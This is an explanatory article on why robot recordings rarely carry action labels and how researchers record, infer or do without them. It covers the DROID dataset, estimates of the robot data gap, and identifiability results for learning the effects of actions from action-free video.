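# The scarcity of action-labelled data and learning cause and effect in the physical world

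## What an action label is and why recordings rarely contain one

A machine that acts in the physical world has to know what its actions will do. Researchers mostly teach this from recordings. The most direct kind pairs what a camera or other sensor captured at each moment with an action label, which records what the machine, or the person steering it, did at that moment. From enough labelled recordings, a model can learn how a scene changes when something is pushed, lifted or left alone. Text and video exist in enormous quantities, but recordings with action labels are scarce, and most were made deliberately. Much current research on robots and on models of the physical world therefore looks for ways to record the missing labels, infer them or do without them.

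### A robot arm pushes a cup

Suppose a person steers a robot arm with seven joints through a linked controller, an arrangement that roboticists call teleoperation, and pushes a cup across a table in four seconds. The documentation of DROID, a public collection of robot-arm recordings, lists what such a record holds. At every time step it stores images from cameras on the wrist and beside the table, the measured position of each joint and of the gripper, and a written instruction such as "push the cup to the left". It also stores what the control system ordered the arm to do: commanded joint positions, commanded joint velocities and a commanded gripper position. Timestamps keep the images and the commands in step. *DROID 1.0.1*, a re-encoded copy of the collection, runs at 15 steps a second, so a four-second push yields 60 steps. With invented numbers, three of them might look like this:

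| Time (s) | Camera image | Measured angle of joint 2 (radians) | Commanded angle of joint 2 (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | Gripper 1 cm from the cup | 0.400 | 0.420 |
| 1.067 | Gripper touches the cup | 0.419 | 0.440 |
| 1.133 | Cup has slid about 1 cm | 0.438 | 0.460 |

The measured angle lags behind the commanded one because motors take time to respond. The image and the measured angles make up the observation, which is what the recording captures of the world at one moment. The commanded angle is the action label, a record of what the agent did, aligned in time with the observations. In other recordings, the action label can be a key press or a measured hand movement. The 60 steps together form a trajectory, which is one continuous recording of an agent acting.

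Two kinds of model can learn from this trajectory. One is a policy, which chooses an action from the current observation. Brian Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) describes the usual training method, behavioural cloning. The model receives the camera images and the robot's state at some point in the sequence and predicts the next joint angles, and training adjusts the model according to how far its prediction is from what the person did. The policy learns what an operator tends to do in front of a cup, but it need not predict what will happen to the cup.

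A dynamics model, which many sources call a world model, does predict that. It takes the present observation and an action and returns the next observation:

p(next observation | observation, action), or in symbols p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ)

The vertical bar means "given". The model returns a probability distribution because a camera image leaves things out, such as whether the cup is full or how slippery the table is. In *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) give a fuller version that uses the whole history of observations and actions. The history helps because two successive images reveal how fast the cup is moving and a single image does not. They distinguish these models, which take a new action at every step, from ordinary video generators, which take one instruction at the start and return a finished clip.

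A planner can use such a model to choose between a push from the left and a push from the right by comparing the images it predicts for each. The recording contains only the push the operator made. To predict the result of the other push correctly, the model must have learned from other trajectories in which someone pushed differently, so the variety of actions in the data matters as much as their number.

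### Why text needs no such label

The language models behind chatbots also learn by predicting what comes next. Potter explains that any existing text can serve as a training example, because the trainer can give the model part of it and have the model predict what follows. A passage of 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) yields 999 such exercises. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to add them.

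A model can be trained on video in the same way, by predicting the next frame instead of the next word. It learns p(next observation | observation), which leaves out the action. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), an opinion paper, explains why this omission doesn't matter for text by treating a language model as a special case of a dynamics model. The state is the text so far, and the only possible action is to add one token, which always produces the same text with that token at the end. The text therefore already records every action the writer took, and there are no consequences left to learn, unlike in the cup example, where the consequence is unknown.

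Dubois illustrates the effect on data supply by comparing roughly 10¹³ tokens of internet text with 10⁹ samples that each contain an observation, an action and the next observation. Dubois gives no source for these order-of-magnitude estimates, and tokens and samples are different units, but a ten-thousandfold difference leaves plenty of room for error.

### Why a camera does not record the command

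DROID's raw release keeps video in MP4 files and the motor data in a separate file, trajectory.h5. Without that file, a viewer could still watch the arm push a cup but couldn't look up the command the controller gave. Nearly all of the world's video was recorded without such data and is called action-free video.

A motor command is a number that a computer sends to a robot's joint, and the human equivalent is a pattern of nerve signals to the muscles of the arm and hand. A camera measures light, so it captures only the visible results of these commands. Some results are barely visible. For example, a hand holding a cup loosely looks much like a hand squeezing it, and the fingers often hide the points of contact. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* shows how this affects existing collections of data.

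*In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) includes a table that marks three widely used human video datasets, Ego4D, EPIC-KITCHENS-100 and Something-Something, as "No robot actions", while the robot datasets in the same table include control signals. In some cases, a model provably cannot infer the actions from the video.

### Why so few recordings contain one

Ken Goldberg (2025) observes in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, a *Science Robotics* editorial, that industry runs thousands of robots around the clock but saves little of the data they generate. This is partly because most of them repeat one motion, such as a weld, so a model would learn little from their logs. Text was already plentiful when language models arrived, because people had written it for each other. Evidence about physical interaction, as *Teach and Grow* (2026) puts it, "does not exist until a robot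 or simulator is run."

Recording a robot takes as long as running it, whereas software can copy a library in minutes. The Robot Report's interview with Goldberg, *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), gives the rate for teleoperation as eight hours of data for eight hours of work. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds that every hour needs hardware, an operator and a reset, which in this example means someone putting the cup back. Operators often cannot feel what the gripper touches, and Potter's understanding is that only a fraction of teleoperated data ends up useful for training.

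Action labels also don't carry over from one body to another. The same seven joint angles put the gripper in different places on two arms whose segments differ in length, and a four-legged robot can't use them at all. Language models start from a shared vocabulary of tokens, but robotics researchers have to build one for actions. *NAT* (2026), which studies how to do this, pooled 156 datasets from real robots, handheld grippers, simulated robots and human hands, for a total of 49,000 hours.

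The data should also cover the many ways a physical scene can vary, and these multiply. *Teach and Grow* gives the number of combinations needed for dense coverage as n₁ × n₂ × … × n_F, where nⱼ is the number of meaningfully different settings of factor j. For a single push, ten cups, ten starting positions, five table surfaces, four kinds of lighting and five camera angles make 10,000 combinations, or about 167 hours at one minute each. Three kinds of gripper raise that to 500 hours. The product is an idealisation, since a model that generalises can skip many of the combinations. But it cannot skip unstable grasps, near collisions and the awkward positions that follow an earlier mistake, which successful demonstrations are least likely to contain.

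### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Goldberg's editorial. He estimated that one person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). The largest robot dataset then reported, which many people and robots had collected in under a year, held about one year of data. At that pace, he wrote, a general-purpose robot with a ChatGPT-sized training set would arrive in 100,000 years.

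The editorial gives little support for how it derived the figure of 100,000 years. It cites a social media post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence for the conversion from tokens to time, and Goldberg's later interview describes the quantity differently, as the time needed to read all the text on the internet. The figure can be reconstructed using the reading speed that Sawtell-Rickson (2026) assumes in *The Scale of Robot Training*, which is 300 words a minute at 1.3 tokens a word, or 23,400 tokens an hour. At that speed, 100,000 years of nonstop reading, or about 877 million hours, corresponds to some 20 trillion tokens. That fits Potter's statement that the biggest models train on tens of trillions.

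The result depends heavily on the choice of corpus. GPT-3, the 2020 language model, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 1,500 years of reading. Epoch AI, a research institute that Potter cites, estimated the total stock of good, accessible text at 300 trillion tokens, or nearly 1.5 million years of reading.

The figures for robot data have also changed. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of policies that take images and written instructions as input, gives 10,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data for frontier systems. The table converts that range, the *NAT* pool and two larger round figures into years of continuous recording.

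| Hours of data | Years, day and night | Factor still missing to 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 88,000 |
| 20,000 | 2.3 | 44,000 |
| 49,000 | 5.6 | 18,000 |
| 270,000 | 31 | 3,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 114 | 880 |

The lower rows are no longer hypothetical. *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (Jang, 2026) estimates that companies in 2026 train on millions of hours of first-person human video, hundreds of thousands of hours from handheld grippers and tens of thousands of hours from teleoperated robots. The forecast of 100,000 years assumed that collection would stay at about one year of data per year, but collection has since grown. The data from teleoperated robots alone still falls short of the amount needed by a factor of 10,000 or more.

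The calculation's unit is a harder problem, because it depends on human reading speed, which has no evident bearing on how much a model learns from an hour of handling cups. The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* instead counts tokens, with a target of 2 trillion, the size of the training set of Meta's Llama 2. A robot that records ten frames a second, each worth one useful token, would need a little over 6,300 years to reach it. The post raises this to 70,000 years to allow for idle time and repetition, then brings it below one year by assuming 1,000 robots and ten years each of simulation and human video for every robot-year.

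The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a frame is worth one token. The post acknowledges that an image takes up hundreds of tokens but discounts the rest as redundant, since one frame of a table looks much like the next. At 100 useful tokens a frame, the 6,300 years would shrink to 63. Nobody has measured how many useful tokens a frame contains. Goldberg expects the estimate to be too low, because he thinks robot training is more complex than language and so needs more data.

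The experience of Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, is a reason to distrust any measure of data in hours. The company gathered 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. That is far more than the one-year dataset in his comparison, but it did not produce a general-purpose robot because all of it concerns one kind of task.

Jang questions whether robots need as much labelled data as there is text. He used to think that home robots would require millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. He now thinks that other kinds of broad data can provide most of a robot's general ability, with a small amount of data from the particular robot added at the end. He points out that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra have begun to perform robot tasks without training specific to them. If he is right, nobody needs to collect 100,000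 years of labelled robot data.

### Abundant behaviour, missing grounding

In *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*, Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026) argue that the world has no shortage of physical behaviour, such as people cooking, factories running and robots failing on camera. They say robotics lacks the means to turn this behaviour into something a robot can learn from, a step they call grounding. Theirs is a position paper with a research agenda and no experiments of its own.

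One example is a person in a sensor suit who places a cup on a tray. The video, the body measurements and the touch sensors run at different rates, so a system must first work out that video frames 30 to 55, motion readings 102 to 180 and a spike in touch at 1.8 seconds belong to one event, the moment when contact begins. A captioning model would output "a person puts a cup on a tray", but a robot needs the position of the cup, the contact, the phase of the task and the change the hand caused.

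The system then needs three more things. It must convert the human movement into one that a particular robot can make, which roboticists call retargeting. It needs a dynamics model that predicts contact, force and stability in addition to producing plausible pictures. And it needs a way to judge results against the goal, because a cup at rest on the table is a success for "put the cup down" and a failure for "pick the cup up".

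Goldberg and Karcini's group agree that ordinary video lacks action labels, which is why YouTube's 35,000 years of footage do not impress Goldberg. They disagree about how precisely the actions must be recovered. Goldberg wants the exact movement of fingers and objects in three dimensions, and in 2025 he did not expect computer vision to extract it from flat images in the foreseeable future. Karcini and colleagues think the robot should reproduce the effect of the movement rather than the movement itself. The cup should end up on the tray, even if a two-fingered gripper moves it along a path that no human hand would take. An approximate reading of the video might then be enough.

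They concede that this only moves the difficulty. A description of how the cup moved must still be translated into commands for a particular body, and so far that translation has required labelled data from the same body. In *DexRoam* (2026), an experiment with recordings of people's whole-body movements, human data cut the number of robot demonstrations needed on three tasks from 50 to 25, but with no robot demonstrations the robot never succeeded.

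## Why video alone cannot settle what an action does: the television example

Karcini's group hopes that robots can learn from the effects visible in ordinary video, although nobody recorded the actions behind them. A simple example shows that no amount of video alone could determine what an action does, even in principle, and shows what kind of extra information would help.

### Three televisions, one recording

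*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) describes a video of a television screen whose channel changes over time. The video would look the same whether the television is broken and changing channels by itself or an unseen person is using a remote control.

Suppose a camera photographs the screen once a minute, and the channel changes between photographs with probability 0.5, whatever happened before. A broken set produces this footage if it does not respond to the remote and changes channel at random in half of the minutes. A working set, which changes channel after every press and at no other time, produces the same footage if a viewer presses the button at random in half of the minutes. With the same viewer, so does a faulty set that responds to three presses out of four and changes by itself in a quarter of the minutes without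 a press. Schur uses the numbers for the faulty set in a proof.

| Television | Chance of a change after a press | Chance of a change without a press | Share of minutes with a press | Chance of a change in the footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Faulty | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Working | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The camera measures only the last column. A million photographs would measure that 0.5 more precisely, but all three sets would still fit. Someone who wants to change the channel needs to know what happens after a press, and the three sets' values for that range from 0.5, which means pressing makes no difference, to 1.

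Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if an unlimited amount of data would determine it, leaving no rival explanation that fits equally well. The effect of the button is not identifiable from this footage. This problem differs from the shortage of data in the 100,000-year estimate because collecting more of the same footage would not solve it.

### What usually follows and what a press causes

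"The channel will change with probability 0.5" is a correct prediction for all three televisions. It is an observational prediction, a statement about what usually follows a situation. An interventional prediction states what follows if someone deliberately takes a given action in that situation. In the notation of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with such questions, the two are:

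p(o′ | o) and p(o′ | o, do(a))

A model trained on action-free video learns p(o′ | o), the distribution of the next observation o′ given the present observation o. A planner needs p(o′ | o, do(a)), where do(a) means that someone sets the action to a, whatever they would otherwise have done.

The television footage does not record the viewer's actions, so it is unclear whether a button press or chance changed the channel. This is a form of confounding, in which something hidden makes a cause look like something else. In the more familiar form, a hidden influence affects both the action and the outcome. Suppose a timer switches the set to the news at eight, and the viewer, who likes the news, presses the button at eight every evening. A complete log of button presses would show a channel change after every press, even if the remote had no batteries. A reader could tell from the log that the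 remote was dead only if the viewer sometimes pressed at other times or sometimes forgot. Action labels therefore prevent actions from being confused with chance, but they do not guarantee that the recorded actions varied enough to show their effects, a problem that also affects driving logs.

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) applies this standard result to dynamics models. A model that only learns to predict recorded transitions can learn correlations between events without learning how the scene would develop under a different action. Kim warns against treating a model's ability to continue a video as evidence that it can predict the effects of interventions, and recommends tests that substitute an action the recording does not contain. A model of the broken television and a model of the working one would continue the footage equally well,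 and only a test that substitutes a different press could distinguish them.

### What footage of several viewers adds

Schur's remedy is to use footage of several people and keep track of who appears in each recording. If the channel changes equally often for every viewer, the natural explanation is that the television changes channels on its own. If it changes more often for some viewers, and the viewers differ only in how they use the remote, the remote must have an effect.

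Let e stand for the viewer and πₑ(a | o) for that viewer's policy, which is the probability that viewer e takes action a when the screen shows o. Then:

p(o′ | o, e) = Σₐ p(o′ | o, a) × πₑ(a | o)

The left side is what the footage of viewer e shows. The right side takes the effect of each action, weights it by how often viewer e chooses that action, and adds up the results. Every viewer's footage is thus a mixture of the same ingredients, the effects p(o′ | o, a), in proportions that depend on the viewer. For the television, write p for the chance of a change after a press, q for the chance without one, rₑ for the share of minutes in which viewer e presses, and cₑ for how often that viewer's channel changes. The formula becomes:

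cₑ = rₑ × p + (1 − rₑ) × q

One viewer gives one equation with three unknowns. Each further viewer adds one equation and one unknown, that viewer's press rate, so there are always two more unknowns than equations. The requirement that every probability lie between 0 and 1 still narrows the possibilities.

Schur proves that the footage nevertheless determines both the effects of the actions and the habits of the demonstrators, up to the naming of the actions, under the following assumptions:

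- The next observation depends only on the present observation and the action, and not on anything earlier.
- The demonstrator affects the next observation only through the action. Schur calls this the exclusion restriction. It fails if, for example, one household has a television with a loose cable.
- The data name the demonstrator in each recording, and the learner knows how many different actions exist.
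- There are at least as many demonstrators, and at least as many possible next observations, as there are actions.
- The effects of the actions are distinct, in the sense that no action's effect is a weighted combination of the others.
- The demonstrators' habits are "sufficiently scattered", a geometrical condition on how much they differ.

Many combinations of effects and habits may reproduce the same footage. Schur puts the effects into a matrix T with one column per action and picks the combination with the smallest det(TᵀT). This determinant is the square of the volume that the columns span, so it is small when the actions have similar effects. The chosen combination therefore gives the actions only as much influence as is needed to explain the differences between demonstrators. Under the assumptions above, the theorem guarantees that this combination is the true one.

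Video alone cannot show whether "action 1" means pressing the button or leaving it alone, because the mathematics works equally well if the two actions are swapped. A few labelled examples settle this. If the possible observations form one connected space and effects change gradually across it, the names settled in one place hold everywhere, but if the space has separate pieces, each needs its own labels. Schur also outlines a way to train neural networks on this principle but reports no experiment with it, so how the method would behave with a finite amount of real video is unknown.

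### How different the viewers must be

Two viewers with clearly different habits are not enough. Suppose one viewer's channel changes in 20% of the minutes and the other's in 80%. A perfect remote explains this if the viewers press in 20% and 80% of the minutes. A weak remote, which works nine times in ten while the set changes by itself one time in ten, explains it too, with press rates of 12.5% and 87.5%:

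0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.2 and 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8

| Remote | Change after a press (p) | Change without a press (q) | First viewer presses | Second viewer presses | det(TᵀT) = (p − q)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 20% | 80% | 1 |
| Weak | 0.9 | 0.1 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 0.64 |
| Weakest that fits | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0% | 100% | 0.36 |

The last column shows the row that Schur's rule selects. With two actions and two outcomes, the determinant reduces to (p − q)², so the rule picks the weakest remote that fits. This choice is correct only if one viewer never presses and the other always does. If the remote is perfect, the rule picks the wrong row.

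The general condition leads to the same conclusion. Schur's paper does not carry out the following calculation for two actions. The proof requires that the viewers' policies, written as pairs (share of presses, share of non-presses), generate by addition and positive scaling every pair (x₁, x₂) for which

x₁ + x₂ ≥ √(x₁² + x₂²)

Squaring both sides leaves 2x₁x₂ ≥ 0. This condition and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 both hold for every pair of non-negative numbers, so the set includes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Pairs of non-negative numbers can add up to (1, 0) only if one of them has a zero in second place, so one viewer must always press. By the same reasoning, there must be another viewer who never presses.

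With three or more actions, no demonstrator has to take the same action every time, but the general form of the inequality still implies that for every action there must be some demonstrator who never takes it. For example, six people choosing among three buttons would qualify if each pressed one button 80% of the time, another 20% of the time and the third never, with a different ordered pair of buttons for each person. The condition must hold separately in every situation that the footage shows. Schur informally describes it as requiring demonstrators to place "meaningfully different relative masses" on the actions, which understates how extreme some demonstrators' choices have to be.

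The strict condition is needed only to recover the effect exactly. Without it, video can still give a range. Every viewer's rate of change must lie between q and p, so once labels have identified which action is the press, rates of 20% and 80% imply that the remote raises the chance of a change by at least 0.6. Rates of 2% and 98% would put the effect between 0.96 and 1. Footage of varied behaviour can therefore narrow down what an action does, and more extreme behaviour gives a narrower range.

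Action labels narrow the possible explanations much faster. A perfect remote never fails, but one that works nine times in ten would get through a run of 50 recorded presses without a failure only about once in 200 runs (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). Fifty labelled presses, made independently of anything else that affects the television, would therefore almost certainly distinguish the two, which no amount of unlabelled footage of these viewers could do.

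### When nothing happens by chance

If a television can never change by itself and every press works, each change in the footage shows that a press occurred. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) generalises this. It studies a method that learns a code for the unseen action between two frames. The paper assumes that the present frame and the action together fix the next frame exactly. Lachapelle proves that, with unlimited video and a finite set of actions, the codes then correspond one to one with the true actions, although which code stands for which action is arbitrary. This holds even if the data do not identify who made each recording.

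The theorem has four further conditions. Effects must vary smoothly with the situation, and different actions must always have different effects. The situations in which people take a given action must form one connected region, since otherwise the same code could mean "left" in one group of scenes and "right" in another. Finally, for any two actions, there must be at least one situation in which people sometimes take one and sometimes the other.

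The method fails if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, as Lachapelle also shows. If a viewer changes the channel whenever the advertisements start and never otherwise, a model can predict the next picture from the advertisements alone. The code for the action then adds nothing to the prediction and can stay constant. Varied behaviour therefore matters here too, even when chance plays no part.

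Computer games are often nearly deterministic, but physical scenes recorded on camera seldom are. A push that looks the same can move a full cup and an empty cup by different amounts, and much of what changes in an ordinary video has nothing to do with the person in it.

### Scenes that move on their own

Passing cars, pedestrians and leaves in the wind move regardless of what the agent does. Researchers call such change exogenous noise. It differs from independent noise, such as camera sensor grain, which is unrelated from one frame to the next. A passing car's position in one frame helps predict its position in the next, so to a learner its motion looks as orderly as that of something an agent controls.

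Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this difference means for learning from video. They studied a two-stage procedure. A model first watches video without action labels and learns a representation, here a rule that assigns each image one of a limited number of codes. The researchers then freeze the representation, and an agent learns a task by trial and reward while seeing only the codes.

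Misra and colleagues prove that, when the only noise is independent noise, a model trained to predict later frames from earlier ones learns to give each distinct situation its own code, and the agent can then find a nearly optimal policy. The upper limit on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of videos, so four times as many videos halve it. The proof requires that the footage include every situation the agent could reach, that the people in it not base their actions on the noise, and that different situations lead to different futures. The result is consistent with the television example because the video teaches the agent to recognise situations, and the agent still has to try the actions to learn what they do.

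The guarantee fails when there is exogenous noise. Misra and colleagues explain why with an image of many identical mazes, each with its own player, where the agent controls only one of the players. Without action labels, nothing shows which maze is the agent's, so a representation has to store the state of every maze to be useful later.

The proof uses a simpler setting, a row of d panels that each show 0 or 1. The agent controls one panel but does not know which, and each of the d possibilities is a separate world. In each world, choosing 0 flips the agent's panel and choosing 1 leaves it unchanged. Every other panel flips by itself with probability 1/3. The people in the video choose 0 a third of the time and 1 the rest of the time, so the controlled panel also flips with probability 1/3, and all d worlds produce statistically identical video.

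The agent earns a reward of 1 if its own panel ends at 1, so it needs to know what that panel shows now. A learner with action labels could see which panel responds to the agent's choices and keep only that one, which takes two codes. With video alone, the learner cannot tell which panel the agent controls. If it keeps just one, it is right in one of the d worlds, and in the others the agent has to guess and earns half the possible reward. Keeping every panel takes 2ᵈ codes, or about 33.5 million for 25 panels. According to the theorem, any representation with at most half that many codes leaves the agent more than 0.01 short of the best possible reward in at least one of the 25 worlds. More video or practice cannot make up the difference, because the lost information never reaches the agent.

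Misra and colleagues also ran the procedure in three small simulated environments. In GridWorld, an agent on a 12-by-12 grid sees only its surroundings and has 12 steps to reach a yellow key. The other two are tasks in ViZDoom, a research platform built on the first-person shooter *Doom*, in which the player must shoot monsters. To add exogenous noise, the researchers overlaid ten coloured diamonds on the picture, which started in random places and moved along fixed paths. They compared ACRO with several methods that learn from video. ACRO learns from labelled recordings by predicting which action came between two images. The diamonds do not help with that prediction, so nothing in its training encourages it to store them.

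Without the diamonds, predicting later frames produced successful agents in both GridWorld and ViZDoom. So did contrastive learning, in which a model learns to judge whether two frames come from the same video. With the diamonds, contrastive learning failed completely. The researchers suspect that the model could judge the pairs by the diamonds' predictable paths alone. Frame prediction still produced working agents, but they scored much lower in GridWorld, and results worsened as the diamonds grew larger or more numerous. When the diamonds instead jumped to random places in every frame, frame prediction did only slightly worse than without them. ACRO performed best in all of these tests.

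The theorem describes the worst case, a world built so that the controlled part looks exactly like everything else. It also covers only compact representations that stay frozen while the agent learns, so it does not apply to a large video model that keeps most of the picture, or to one that trains further on labelled recordings. Misra and colleagues expect video to work better where the agent's own state predicts the next frame better than any other equally small piece of information. They give the example of 3D games, where turning the player changes the whole view. A fixed camera on a busy street would be much harder.

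Later experiments suggest that the problem also arises outside contrived worlds. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) used simulated bodies that run, hop and walk in front of moving video backgrounds, seen through a shaking camera. Each task had 5,000 recordings, of which at most 128 (about 2.5%) had action labels. A standard method for inferring actions without labels did worse than imitating the few labelled recordings and ignoring the rest. An improved method that used the same labels while the model was still learning its action codes, rather than only afterwards, raised performance 4.2-fold on average, to 44% of the score of a policy trained with every action label.

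### Does real video contain enough variation?

Misra's proof assumes that all the footage comes from the same behaviour, and the television example has only one viewer. Real video shows millions of people who act differently in similar situations, so it may already contain the variation that a learner needs.

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2025), in *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets*, turn this idea into a theorem that answers Misra and colleagues directly. They take videos of two agents with different habits in the same environment. Only what the agents control behaves differently between the two sets of videos. Their algorithm, CRAFT, learns to tell which agent a pair of successive frames came from, and the features that help with this are the controllable ones. In the world of panels, suppose a second person chooses 0 two thirds of the time. The controlled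 panel then flips two thirds of the time in that person's videos, while the others still flip one third of the time, so it stands out. The amount of video CRAFT needs does not depend explicitly on how complicated the background is.

This is a good way to identify which part of a scene an agent can control, and the two agents need to differ only by some known minimum factor, not by an extreme amount. However, the guarantee holds only if the learner knows which agent made each video, the controllable part of the world responds to actions without any randomness, and the agents behave differently in every situation the video covers. Levine and colleagues tested the algorithm only on a toy problem. Even when CRAFT succeeds, it does not measure how strongly an action affects the scene. Measuring that with the television calculation still requires viewers at the extremes.

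Internet video is unlikely to meet these conditions. Missing names are probably the smallest obstacle. If the viewers at 20% and 80% are pooled in equal parts, the channel changes half the time, as in the original puzzle, but a long enough recording of each viewer would separate them again without names. Ordinary videos rarely return to the same situation often enough for that. People who act differently may also differ in other ways that affect the outcome. For example, people who push their cups harder may own heavier cups or smoother tables. The person then affects the outcome by a route other than the action, which Schur's exclusion restriction forbids.

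People also respond to the background. Misra and colleagues assume they don't, on the grounds that a player will not turn left because leaves are moving in a game, and Levine and colleagues rely on a similar assumption. This assumption fails in traffic. A driver brakes because the car ahead has slowed, so the other car influences both the driver's action and what the camera records next, as the clock did with the television timer. Variation between people is most useful when it comes from something unrelated to the scene, such as taste or habit. Schur compares it to an instrumental variable, the statistician's term for something that shifts an action and affects the outcome only through that action. Much of the variation in real video is not of that kind.

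### Different actions, the same picture

Even without randomness, an image may not be enough to identify an action, because different causes can produce the same change. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to the function f(u) = u². Both 1 and −1 give the output 1, so nobody can tell from the output which number went in.

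They locate this ambiguity in two places along the way from action to video. The action a combines with uncontrolled influences ξ, such as wind or a moving camera, to change the physical state s, and the camera then turns that change into a change in the picture:

(a, ξ) → Δs → Δx

Different physical changes can produce the same picture. For example, a cup sliding away from the camera and a cup shrinking would look much alike. Different combinations of action and outside influence can also produce the same physical change. A trolley can move one metre after a light push with a tailwind or a harder push without one, so knowing Δs exactly would not reveal which push it was. Lachapelle's theorem avoids this problem because it allows no outside influences and requires every action to have its own visible effect.

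When several things move at once, a learner also has no principled way to decide which movement counts as the action. Nam and colleagues conclude that learning from video alone should aim for an organised summary of everything that changed, rather than the true action. A small set of action labels can later connect this summary to real commands. They note that related theory might allow a learner to separate the underlying causes of change under much stronger assumptions. The causes would have to vary independently of one another in any given situation, their patterns would have to differ enough between situations, and no two combinations of causes could look alike. They do not claim that their method meets these assumptions.

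That method first learns a vocabulary of small local changes, such as a shifting edge, and then combines them into a code for the whole transition. Nam and colleagues tested it on two of the simulated tasks with moving backgrounds that Nikulin's group had used. With 32 labelled recordings, it scored an average of 43.8 at making a cheetah run, against 13.6 for an earlier method with codes of the same size. At making a two-legged walker run, it scored 28.9 and the earlier method scored 23.9, but another baseline did slightly better than both. The scores varied widely between runs.

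Extra labels helped the new method more than the old one. In one version, going from 16 labelled recordings to 128 raised the new method's cheetah score from 34 to 61 and the old method's from 5 to 15. Labels cannot restore information that a code has lost, so how much they help depends on how much of the scene's change the code has kept.

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, an October 2026 survey, lists remedies besides action labels. They include filming a scene from several angles, which can separate camera movement from movement in the scene, and paired interventions, which can identify the changes the agent caused. For the television, a paired intervention would mean filming two similar minutes, with a press in only one, and repeating this until chance differences average out. Someone has to decide when to press and note it down, which amounts to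 recording an action label.

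## Teleoperated robots: DROID and the data-collection centres

Unlike the television footage, a teleoperated recording includes the operator's actions alongside the video. DROID is a useful main example because the project published its hardware, procedure and failed attempts along with the data.

### How operators make a trajectory

Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024), in *DROID*, describe a set-up that one can wheel from room to room. A Franka Panda, a research arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, stands on a desk with wheels. Two stereo cameras watch from tripods on the desk and a third sits on the wrist. The operator holds the controllers of a virtual-reality headset. The gripper follows the position and rotation of the operator's hand, and the operator also controls how far it opens. A session goes as follows:

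1. The collector rolls the robot to a new place, preferably a cluttered one with several things to do, and points the cameras.
2. With a checkerboard as a reference, software works out where each outer camera is.
3. The collector enters every task that the scene allows. Before each recording, the software picks one of them at random.
4. The operator performs the task while the system records images, measurements and commands.
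5. The collector marks the attempt as a success or a failure. Now and then the software asks for a change, such as a nudge to the desk, different lighting or another object on the table.
6. After at most about 100 recordings, or 20 minutes of data, the collector moves on. Crowd workers later write up to three instructions for each recording.

Khazatsky and colleagues introduced the random choice of task to stop collectors from favouring easy tasks and nearby objects. It also makes cause and effect easier to learn. An operator left to choose mostly reacts to what is on the table, which creates the same problem as the viewer who always pressed the button at eight o'clock. When software picks between "close the drawer" and "put the cup in the sink", the recordings show the arm doing different things in the same scene for reasons unrelated to the scene. How the operator carries out each task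 still depends on what they see.

### Which number is the action

An operator's movement passes through several conversions before a motor turns, and a dataset can store the result of any of them. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025), which documents a large Chinese collection of humanoid recordings, describes a common sequence. The hand controller supplies a target position and rotation for the robot's hand or gripper, called the end effector. Software then finds joint angles that reach that target. The motors drive the joints toward those angles, and sensors measure where the joints actually are.

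An end-effector action usually consists of seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. A joint action for the Franka arm has eight, one for each of its seven joints and one for the gripper. DROID records both. Joint commands fix the posture of the whole arm, including the elbow, but do not carry over to an arm with different proportions. End-effector commands transfer more easily, provided both robots measure position from the same point and along the same axes.

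The difference between a commanded and a measured position matters most during contact. If an operator commands the gripper to a point 2 cm inside a heavy box that does not move, the measured position stays at the surface of the box. Many arm controllers behave like springs, so the arm pushes with a force of roughly the stiffness times the gap between the two positions. At a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, that is 300 × 0.02 = 6 newtons. A record of measured positions alone would show that the arm was touching the box, but not that it was pushing.

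Some action labels in large collections are measurements rather than commands. *RoboMIND 2.0* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two wheeled robots whose operators push the base by hand while the system logs its speed. The label for the base is the resulting motion, because nobody sent the wheels a command.

In *LocoManiLab* (2026), operators control a humanoid through a whole-body controller, software that turns their commands into coordinated movements. The recordings store these commands separately from the robot's measured state. A dynamics model trained on the commands learns the behaviour of the robot and its controller together, so the same command could have a different effect under a new controller.

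### What DROID contains and what its makers tested

Fifty people at 13 institutions in North America, Asia and Europe collected the DROID dataset over 12 months, using 18 copies of the same robot. They made 76,000 successful recordings, which average 17 seconds and total 350 hours. The public release also includes the 16,000 attempts that failed, about one in six.

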